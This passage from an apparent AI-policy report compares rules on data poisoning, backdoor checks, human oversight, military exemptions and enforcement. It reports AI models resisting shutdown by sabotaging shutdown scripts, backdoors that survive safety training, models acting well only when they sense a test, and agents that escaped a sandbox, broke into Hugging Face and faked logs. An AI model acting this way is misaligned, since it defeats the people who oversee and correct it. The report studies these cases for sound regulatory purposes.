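Of the texts that cover the model itself, only the EU Code has a binding law behind it.

### A poisoned training set

Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier examples, trains its software agent on a billion public documents. Someone has planted 250 documents among them, which teach the agent to skip a security check whenever a certain phrase appears in a task. Otherwise, the agent works normally.

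The number 250 comes from an experiment by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. The poisoned documents made up only about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data.

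The experiment tested a simple backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Teaching an agent to skip a security check might take many more poisoned documents, and today's leading models are much larger than those tested. Still, the result suggests that developers can't rely on a huge training set to dilute the poison.

Alder's problem began as a security failure, because an outsider got material into the training data. It is now also an alignment failure, because the agent has a tendency that Alder didn't intend and that ordinary tests don't reveal. An evaluator who saw the agent skip a check might be unable to tell whether an attacker or a flaw in Alder's own training had caused it.

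The existing rules on data would probably not catch the poisoning. Under GB/T 45654, a manual check of 4,000 documents would have about a 0.1 percent chance of including any of the 250 poisoned documents. The automated check of a tenth of the data would cover about 25 of them, but it screens for illegal or "unhealthy" content, which these documents needn't contain. Even if the software flagged all 25, they would have no noticeable effect on whether the data met the 98 percent pass mark.

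EN 304 223 would help more after the data had been poisoned. ETSI acknowledges that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". If Alder had recorded the source and date of each document, and someone later reported a poisoned website, it could find the documents from that site and retrain the agent without them. But the standard only recommends recording these details, so Alder could comply without having them.

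### How much a backdoor check could find

More of the same testing wouldn't help Alder much. If none of its 2,000 test tasks contains the phrase, all of them could go well. The usual calculation would then put the rate of misbehaviour below 0.15 percent, but that figure applies only to tasks like those in the test, and the rate could be 100 percent when the phrase is present.

Alder also cannot test every phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and testing them all would take about four years, even at a million per second.

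Better methods look for traces that the poisoning leaves inside the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that uses models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. It detected 36 of 41 models (88 percent) with backdoors that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. The scanner needs access to the weights, which a developer has but most customers of a closed model don't.

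A required check could therefore catch many simple backdoors if companies used a good scanner. These results don't show how well the scanner would detect backdoors designed to evade it.

In GB/T 45654, the Standardization Administration of China tells the assessor to look for a technical plan for detecting and handling backdoors, and for records that the company carried it out. The standard doesn't specify a method or a detection rate, so a company that ran a weak scan every month and found nothing could pass. The regulator would learn more by planting backdoors in ten of 20 small models, giving the company all 20, and counting how many of the ten it found and how many clean models it wrongly flagged.

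Finding a backdoor also doesn't mean a company can remove it. The standard suggests more fine-tuning, or "machine unlearning", which tries to make a model forget something. *Sleeper Agents*, an earlier Anthropic study (Hubinger et al., 2024), found that backdoors survived standard safety training. Training on examples designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they seemed safer even though the backdoor remained. After a repair, an assessor would need to retest the model with the original trigger and variations on it.

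A harmful tendency that arises without an attacker may be even harder to find, because there are no planted documents to trace and perhaps no special trigger phrase. For example, a model might behave well when it detects signs of a test and misbehave when it doesn't. A scanner that searches for unusual phrases would probably miss this.

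## Human oversight and the power to stop a system

Tests and security checks will miss some harmful behaviour, so people also need to be able to notice and stop it while a system is running. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on this kind of oversight, but they don't apply yet.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, marks exams, scores people's credit or assists in surgery. The article does not cover general-purpose models as such. If a company builds a recruitment tool on another firm's language model, the company that sells the tool has to comply. A coding agent that nobody intends for a high-risk use falls outside the article, however little supervision it has.

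The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers can build in the necessary measures, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the overseer must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The recruiter must be able to understand what the tool does well and badly, monitor it and spot anomalies. She needs to know, for example, if it ranks people with career breaks unreliably. An assessor could show recruiters 20 applications and ask for which ones they would distrust the tool's ranking. Understanding a generative model is harder, because even its developer may not know all its weaknesses.

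**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The Act only requires the provider to enable the recruiter to "remain aware" of this bias, so a warning on the screen might be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers. This division matters because the employer, as deployer, usually decides how many applications the recruiter must process in an hour, and the provider can't change that by improving the screen.

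A person overseeing a system needs to be able to interpret its output. A score of 82 is useless to a recruiter who can't tell whether it measures experience or similarity to past employees. A plausible explanation from the model isn't enough to establish which it measures.

The person overseeing the tool must be able to ignore it, overrule it or reverse its output. An assessor can check this by asking her to restore a rejected applicant, though reversal is much less useful once the rejection email has gone out.

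The person overseeing the system must be able to intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For a recruitment tool, a safe state might mean freezing every application and holding all outgoing email. For a surgical robot, cutting the power halfway through an operation could be the most dangerous option.

Overriding and stopping are fairly easy to test. The other three abilities depend on the person as well as the product, and the provider's duty is to enable them. A provider could therefore argue that it had complied even if most recruiters missed most of the tool's mistakes. Deployers have separate duties under Article 26. According to the German engineering association VDE, these include carrying out the oversight measures and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise.

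Article 14 sets a minimum number of overseers only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The rule has exceptions for police and border authorities.

### The delay and the unfinished standard

In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amending law, often called the AI Omnibus, that delayed Article 14 along with the other high-risk rules. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

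A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Developers update most generative AI products often, so this exemption may not last long, but it gives a company a reason to launch a recruitment agent in November 2027 instead of January 2028.

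Some critics of the delay think the rules were too heavy from the start. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time. Whether the extra time helps will depend largely on the technical standards, which are supposed to define for companies what "effectively overseen" means in practice.

Those standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The rest were still in development, and the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

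The standard on oversight, EN 18229-3, is a draft. Germany's standards body published it in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Britain's standards body is also inviting comments. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as applying to all sectors.

The draft has clauses on several practical problems that Article 14 leaves open. DIN lists reaction time, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias, and cases where it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time. It also separates three kinds of oversight: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. If harm occurs within two seconds and the overseer needs two minutes to react, continuous monitoring won't prevent it, and the provider needs another safeguard.

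EN 18229-3 could be published with known weaknesses. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies writing the standards, decided to skip the formal vote on delayed AI standards that receive a positive response at the comment stage, and to deal with the comments in the next version. If they do this for EN 18229-3 and a reader shows that one of its tests is too easy, the test may not be corrected until the second edition.

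Outsiders also have trouble following the work. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after a standard is published, officials will review it against the Act, and that companies gain a presumption of conformity only once the EU's Official Journal lists it.

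### Principle 4 of the European security standard

EN 304 223 already covers oversight in its fourth principle, "Enable human responsibility for AI systems". Of the five provisions under this heading, four use "should":

- Developers or operators should build in capabilities for human oversight.
- Developers should make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for.
- Developers should verify that the system includes the security controls specified by whoever controls the data.
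- Developers and operators should tell users which uses are prohibited.

The remaining "shall" provision applies only where human oversight is a risk control. Suppose a company is worried that its purchasing agent might pay a fake invoice. If it decides that an employee will approve every payment, it must design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures to ensure this approval reduces the risk. The verification requirement is the most useful part of the provision, because an assessor can ask for proof. The company might plant 50 fake invoices and count how many the employee stops.

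If the company instead caps each payment at €500 and involves no one, the "shall" requirement never applies. This is reasonable for a security standard, since a cap may work better than relying on a tired employee.

None of ETSI's provisions requires a way to stop a system. The closest is a recommendation that operators be able to restore a "known good state" as part of disaster recovery.

### Rules for agents

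Article 14 works best for a system that gives a person an answer and waits for them to act on it. An agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file by the time anyone checks. Approval before risky actions, logs, limits on the agent's authority, and a tested shutdown procedure would help. Existing rules cover some of these safeguards better than others.

China has the most active policy. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported that the internet regulator and two economic ministries issued guidelines on agents in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* says this was the first time China had treated agents as a separate subject of governance. The guidelines leave users the final say and require that users can see what an agent does, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive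 AI Agent Regulations*. Sectors such as healthcare and public safety will be subject to mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves.

The same guidelines set a target of 70 percent adoption across major industries by 2027. Giving the user the final decision could mean that the user approves each payment in advance or can only cancel it afterwards, and companies under pressure to adopt agents quickly will probably prefer the second reading.

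China's first national standard on connecting agents followed in June. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes a unified identity system. The technology site iXBT reports that the standard covers registration, credentials, access control and calls to outside services. It therefore deals with limits on agents' authority and could help investigators trace an action to a particular agent, but identification alone wouldn't stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately had.

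In November, 20 Chinese organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a voluntary pact on agents. The eight measures listed in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) include trust mechanisms, security, internal governance and faster deployment in industry. None specifically mentions approval or shutdown.

Chinese courts may create stronger incentives for human oversight. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court bases liability for generative AI software on fault and that, according to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers. A company that let an agent act without human approval might have to show why this was reasonable.

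In the United States, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It promotes industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. Any resulting standards will be voluntary, as are the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA on misbehaving agents. Federal agencies must have a fail-safe for high-impact uses, but only where practicable.

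The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. An agent that screens applicants will need a stop function under Article 14, and the Act separately requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 14 doesn't require approval before each action, apart from the two-person check on biometric matches. EN 304 223 uses "shall" in its provisions on logs and limits on permissions, which apply to agents and other systems alike.

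The UK has no binding rules specifically for AI agents. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, stressed in a January 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for how their agents handle personal data. Under UK data protection law, people can ask for human intervention in a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement. A rejected applicant can use that right after the decision, whereas a rule requiring human approval would have involved a person before it.

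Across the four jurisdictions, logs and limits on authority are the easiest safeguards to find. No binding rule appears to set a pass mark for shutting down an agent.

### Whether people catch the errors

Experiments suggest that a person overseeing an AI system may well miss its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82.3 and 45.5 percent of the time, respectively.

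Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion from the system. A real product would make fewer mistakes than this one, but each might be harder to catch because the radiologists would have more reason to trust it.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments covering many kinds of task and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to outperform people alone when they were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a problem for oversight rules, because companies are most likely to deploy an AI system where it already outperforms their staff.

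These experiments mostly tested advice, and people may supervise agents differently. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent let it act without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That may be better supervision, but these figures don't show how many errors either group missed.

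Human oversight still has value because a person may know something the system doesn't, and someone has to be responsible for the decision. But IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes one expert who complained that too many people treat oversight as a panacea. The evidence supports that complaint and suggests that regulators should ask for the measured rate at which overseers catch errors, as well as the overseers' names.

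### One recruiter and 500 actions an hour

Suppose the recruitment tool becomes an agent that opens files, ranks applicants, updates records and sends emails. It takes 500 actions an hour, and one recruiter supervises it. If she gives every action the same attention and never takes a break, she has 7.2 seconds for each. In that time she can see that the agent rejected someone, but she can't read the person's CV.

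If a proper check takes three minutes, she can check 20 of the 500 actions each hour, or 4 percent. If five of the 500 are serious mistakes, such as rejecting a qualified applicant, and she picks actions at random, she will come across one serious mistake every five hours on average, while 24 others go through.

Software could choose the 20 actions for her. If it flags four of the five mistakes and she recognises three of those, two mistakes an hour still go through, or 16 in an eight-hour day. Sixteen of her 20 alerts each hour are false alarms, so she may start dismissing alerts too quickly.

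The employer could instead make the agent wait for approval before doing anything that is hard to undo. If 60 of the 500 actions are rejections, job offers or deletions, checking them properly takes three hours for every hour of the agent's work. The employer must then either use three recruiters or run the agent at a third of its speed. Either choice costs much of the money the agent was supposed to save, so an employer with only a vague duty of "oversight" will tend to settle for checking each action for 7.2 seconds.

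Even with a stop button, the agent would take about 17 more actions if she needed two minutes to realise that something is wrong and press it. Holding every email for ten minutes would let her prevent most of the damage, with almost no downside for applicants.

Once Article 14 applies, the provider could point out that the overseer can override the agent and stop it at any moment. An authority could reply that nobody can "effectively" oversee 500 actions an hour, and that the article requires oversight to match the system's autonomy and risks. The authority has the better argument, but the article sets no minimum time per decision. The draft standard's clauses on overload and reaction time are the obvious place to add one.

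### Where augmentation appears

A recruiter can supervise an AI agent only if she can still judge applicants herself. Three existing provisions come close to requiring AI systems to augment human judgement in this way.

The AI Act's duty on AI literacy, in Article 4, already applies. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they must "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. Legislators wrote that the stricter duty was unsuitable for some organisations and burdened small companies in particular.

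The duty is still broad. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* explains that the duty covers organisations of any size, ordinary chatbots, and contractors as well as employees. An organisation that did nothing would breach it, but a short training video might be enough for many. The duty concerns knowledge of AI, but the recruiter could learn exactly how the agent works and still lose her ability to assess an applicant without it.

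The second is EN 304 223's recommendation that developers make outputs easy for people to assess, for example by making them explainable or interpretable. Showing which lines of a CV the agent had relied on would support the recruiter's judgement. The provision uses "should" and doesn't specify how an assessor would measure "easy".

China's GB/T 45654 requires providers to fully demonstrate the necessity, applicability and safety of using generative AI in each field their service covers. On a generous reading, a company must explain why a task needs AI at all. Few other AI rules require such an explanation.

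The assessment is much weaker than the wording suggests. An assessor reads the documents that describe the service and looks for a sufficient justification. The Standardization Administration of China doesn't define "necessity", so a provider could probably satisfy the assessor by writing that recruiters are busy. The provider doesn't have to compare the service with a version that leaves more of the work to people, or consider what happens to their skills.

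The same standard requires monitoring staff to follow national policy and analyse complaints, in order to improve the quality and safety of content. Their listed duties do not include approving an agent's actions.

### Whether a model will accept being stopped

A stop function is part of the equipment around a model, so testing it reveals little about whether the model itself accepts being stopped. An engineer can press the recruitment agent's stop button 300 times, see the agent halt within a second each time, and learn almost nothing about what it would do if it saw the shutdown coming and could prevent it. For example, it might give the recruiter a misleading reason to let it continue.

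Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would allow a shutdown. They gave models a series of simple maths problems on a computer the models could control. Partway through, the models learned that the computer would shut down if they asked for another problem. A model could allow the shutdown and leave the work unfinished, or tamper with the shutdown script and carry on.

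*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script. Some did so in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Results varied greatly between models and with the wording of the prompt. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a company would normally put a rule for all users.

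The results don't show that the models wanted to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an early version of the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They argued that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and had put the task first. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Palisade's later trials included clearer instructions, but some models still resisted.

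Why an agent resists being stopped matters less to a supervisor than whether it does. An agent that disables its off switch because it puts finishing the task first is still out of control, and real instructions are often ambiguous. The reason does affect the remedy, because clearer instructions or different training may fix a model that misunderstood, while a model that was protecting itself might learn to hide its resistance.

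Palisade tried a physical version in 2026, with a language model controlling a robot dog on patrol. When the model noticed someone pressing a red shutdown button, it interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 runs on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. The real-robot runs show that the behaviour isn't limited to maths problems on a screen, but ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

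These models are now old, and a developer can train newer ones to leave a shutdown script alone. A good score on Palisade's test would then be weaker evidence of how a model behaves in other situations, particularly if the model recognised the test. An assessor could make the test harder to prepare for by leaving a decoy switch within the model's reach during varied tasks and counting how often the model interferes with it.

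The EU's Code of Practice addresses a model's resistance to being stopped only for providers of the most capable models. A company that builds a recruitment agent on a smaller model has to satisfy only Article 14 of the AI Act on this point, which requires a stop button but not a test of whether the model will tamper with it.

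## Where the rules do not apply: defence, internal use and other exemptions

All four jurisdictions exempt some AI from their rules, usually because of who uses it or because it is still unreleased. Some exempt systems could do enormous damage if people lost control of them. For example, the rules on oversight and stop buttons in Article 14 of the EU AI Act will not cover a system that an army uses only for military purposes.

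### What each text leaves out

The AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company runs them (*Article 2*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still applies to a company that sells a translation tool to both armies and hospitals.

The exemption grew during the negotiations. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) quotes the Commission's original proposal, in which the exemption mentioned only military purposes. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the final version goes against earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. For example, if police scan faces at a stadium after a terrorist threat, a government could describe the purpose as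 national security or public security.

China's Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, such as a bank with an internal assistant or a laboratory with an unreleased model. An army's planning tool is exempt on the same basis, so a separate military exemption is unnecessary.

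In the United States, M-25-21's minimum practices do not cover national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, for commanding forces or as an integral part of a weapon. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to write a separate policy for these systems within 90 days and to keep it consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate" (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). He also ordered a classified annex, so outsiders may never see some of the rules.

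### Military policies on human judgement

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every attack.

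The directive is more specific about engineering. Operators need clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request instructions. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, but the directive sets no pass mark. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. The 2023 revision added ethical principles and a flowchart for approvals but no major new limits on development, according to Breaking Defense.

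The directive covers weapons, so it may miss much of what a language model does in a war. Suppose a model reads surveillance reports and proposes 50 targets an hour to one officer. The model probably isn't itself a weapon system, but the officer has only 72 seconds to judge each target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system.

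The 2023 version still appears to be current. NSPM-11 required an update by 3 September 2026, followed by yearly reviews, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* urged officials to use the update to tighten definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with those that an operator only supervises. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving ahead with a new Autonomous Warfare Command and recently set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

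Nobody outside the government can directly enforce the directive. The defence secretary can rewrite it, and NSPM-11 gives private parties no enforceable rights. Congress could put limits into law, and a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

Britain's policy covers military AI more broadly, including software that isn't part of a weapon. The first part of JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, is a directive to the ministry's staff. The current version appears to be 1.1, from November 2024. The directive sets five principles (human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability) and has sections on safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life. UK Defence Journal reported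 that each major defence organisation has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance.

These officers work for the organisations they oversee. Parliament can question ministers but does not approve individual systems. Outsiders can't judge how demanding the ethical risk assessment is, because its toolkit is in the second part, which AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936* describes as unavailable to the public. Insiders may also find the policy hard to apply. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines practical difficulties in turning the first part into assurance work.

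China has published diplomatic positions but apparently no military directive comparable to 3000.09 or JSP 936. In a 2021 position paper, it called for weapons to remain under human control. In a 2022 working paper for United Nations talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described these as weapons that are lethal, act without any human intervention, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

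A weapon that chose its own targets but had a working off switch would not fit that description, even if nobody was watching it. Neither paper sets a test or gives an outside body the power to inspect Chinese weapons.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In the best-known dispute over military use of a language model, the limits came from a contract. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use its Claude models for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

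Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon said that it needed Claude for every lawful purpose and that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Officials also said that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation.

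On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

In August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It also found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a deployed model. The government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

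In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the majority said restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear more such restrictions. The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at saboteurs and hostile states, not at a contractor openly enforcing its terms, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

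On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely. The Pentagon's chief technology officer had already said in September that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

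The two courts emphasised different kinds of restriction. One is a ban in a contract, which does not itself stop a model from doing what is banned, and Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon was obeying it. The other is a refusal that Anthropic trained into Claude, which works automatically, even on a military network and when an officer's request is lawful.

NSPM-11 settles this conflict in the government's favour. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. That protects soldiers from losing a tool during a battle. But if Anthropic discovered a dangerous tendency in a fielded model, the government would have to act, because Anthropic could not correct the model on its own. NSPM-11 requires systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor them and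 take corrective action, but it doesn't specify how quickly an operator must be able to do so.

No technical standard would have resolved the dispute. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its review. Constantin points out that a European company refusing a military use would also have to rely on its contract.

### Unreleased models and research systems

The AI Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model or system reaches the market, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. Some duties begin earlier, such as the duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, which can happen before training ends. But a company that kept a powerful model for its own research could put off most other duties for months.

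The American state laws go further on internal use, requiring large developers to report on catastrophic risks from it. The European security standard, EN 304 223, is not designed for academics who build systems only for research and will never deploy them.

Exempting research makes more sense for a student who trains a small model on a laptop than for a company running hundreds of capable agents. An agent can cause harm without being on sale, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

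### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model, but duties that apply before publication still work. In the EU, the provider of an open-weight model with systemic risk must assess it and send the AI Office a report. Less capable models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation duties. Under the state laws, large developers must publish a framework whether or not they publish the weights.

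After publishing a model, the developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone use it. It also can't monitor private copies, shut them down or restore safeguards that users have removed. A regulator can order the developer to withdraw the model, but this would only stop new downloads from official sources.

People who modify a model rarely take on its provider's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. In China, the Interim Measures still apply to anyone who offers the modified model to the public, but not to someone who runs it privately.

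The decision to publish a model's weights is therefore the last point at which a rule on the developer can be fully effective in keeping the model under human control. Open weights do make alignment easier to check, because independent researchers can examine the model without the developer's permission.

### A worked example: one model, three customers

Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier examples, sells the same model as a public chatbot, as an assistant for staff at a civilian ministry, and as a tool that suggests targets to an army. In each jurisdiction, the customers are local.

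| | Public chatbot | Ministry's internal assistant | Army's targeting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Duties on the model; notice that it is AI; bans on harmful practices | Little falls away; oversight duties are added from December 2027 if the use is high-risk | Notice, bans and oversight duties fall away; duties on the model remain because Alder also sells it to civilians |
| China | Content exam, filing and labels | Exam and filing fall away because the public has no access | No published military test replaces them |
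| UK | Data protection law; the Online Safety Act for some services | Online Safety Act falls away | JSP 936 applies inside the ministry; data protection law has defence exemptions |
| US | State laws on frontier developers; chatbot laws for companion products | Chatbot laws fall away; federal contract terms apply, with minimum practices for high-impact uses | Minimum practices fall away; NSPM-11 applies, and Directive 3000.09 if the tool is part of a weapon; state duties on Alder remain |

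In China, most of the duties do not apply to a model that the public can't use. In the EU, most of them still apply to such a model until the military buys it.

Suppose Alder's model hides an action from its monitor in 2 percent of tests. In the EU, the AI Office should learn this from Alder's Model Report. The army would probably have to ask for the report in its contract, and no civilian regulator could stop the army from using the tool. If Alder trained a separate model for the army alone, there might be no Model Report. Lawyers could dispute this, because the military exemption in Article 2 mentions AI systems but not models.

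### Whether defence should be exempt

The EU gives its main reasons in a recital to the Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, the EU treaties justify the exemption, and public international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI. Secrecy and speed are practical reasons. A published test showing that a drone fails in fog would help an enemy, and an army under attack may not be able to wait 20 business days for an evaluation. Supporters can also argue, as the majority did in the Anthropic case, that elected governments should decide how to balance the risks of war, rather than companies or standards committees.

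Commanders also have their own reasons to want control, because a weapon that does not stop when ordered could kill their troops. That incentive may weaken when an army fears that its rival will deploy first. It is weaker still for domestic surveillance, where most of the harm falls on people outside the agency. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticised NSPM-11 for offering "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

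International law also leaves a technical gap. It can make an attack on civilians illegal, but it doesn't limit how often a model may fail to follow a stop order during testing. Military systems arguably need more testing than civilian ones, because an enemy will try to deceive and tamper with them.

The need for secrecy is a convincing argument against publication but a much weaker one against testing. Evaluators with security clearances could run shutdown tests from outside the chain of command and report the results privately to a legislative committee. Part of the groundwork may already exist in the United States, where NSPM-11 directed defence and intelligence officials to submit standard test methods by early October 2026, though it doesn't require anyone outside the national security agencies to apply them.

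## Who checks, and what follows a failure

A rule's effect depends on who can inspect a company or a model, what they can order, and what penalties they can impose if the company refuses. Most of these powers are new. Their first serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's servers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks and confined them to a sandbox. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI said they reasoned that Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test. They broke in partly by using stolen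 credentials. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack a real company.

The evaluation was supposed to reveal hacking ability, so the hacking itself was unsurprising. The alignment failure was that the agents ignored the limits of the task. A later investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board and 700 had joined the attack. Mission Local reported that agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

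| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which had stopped the intrusion itself, tells the public about it |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 10 August | A California official says the law did not require a report |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research publish their findings |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that the EU has questioned OpenAI about the break-in |
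| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

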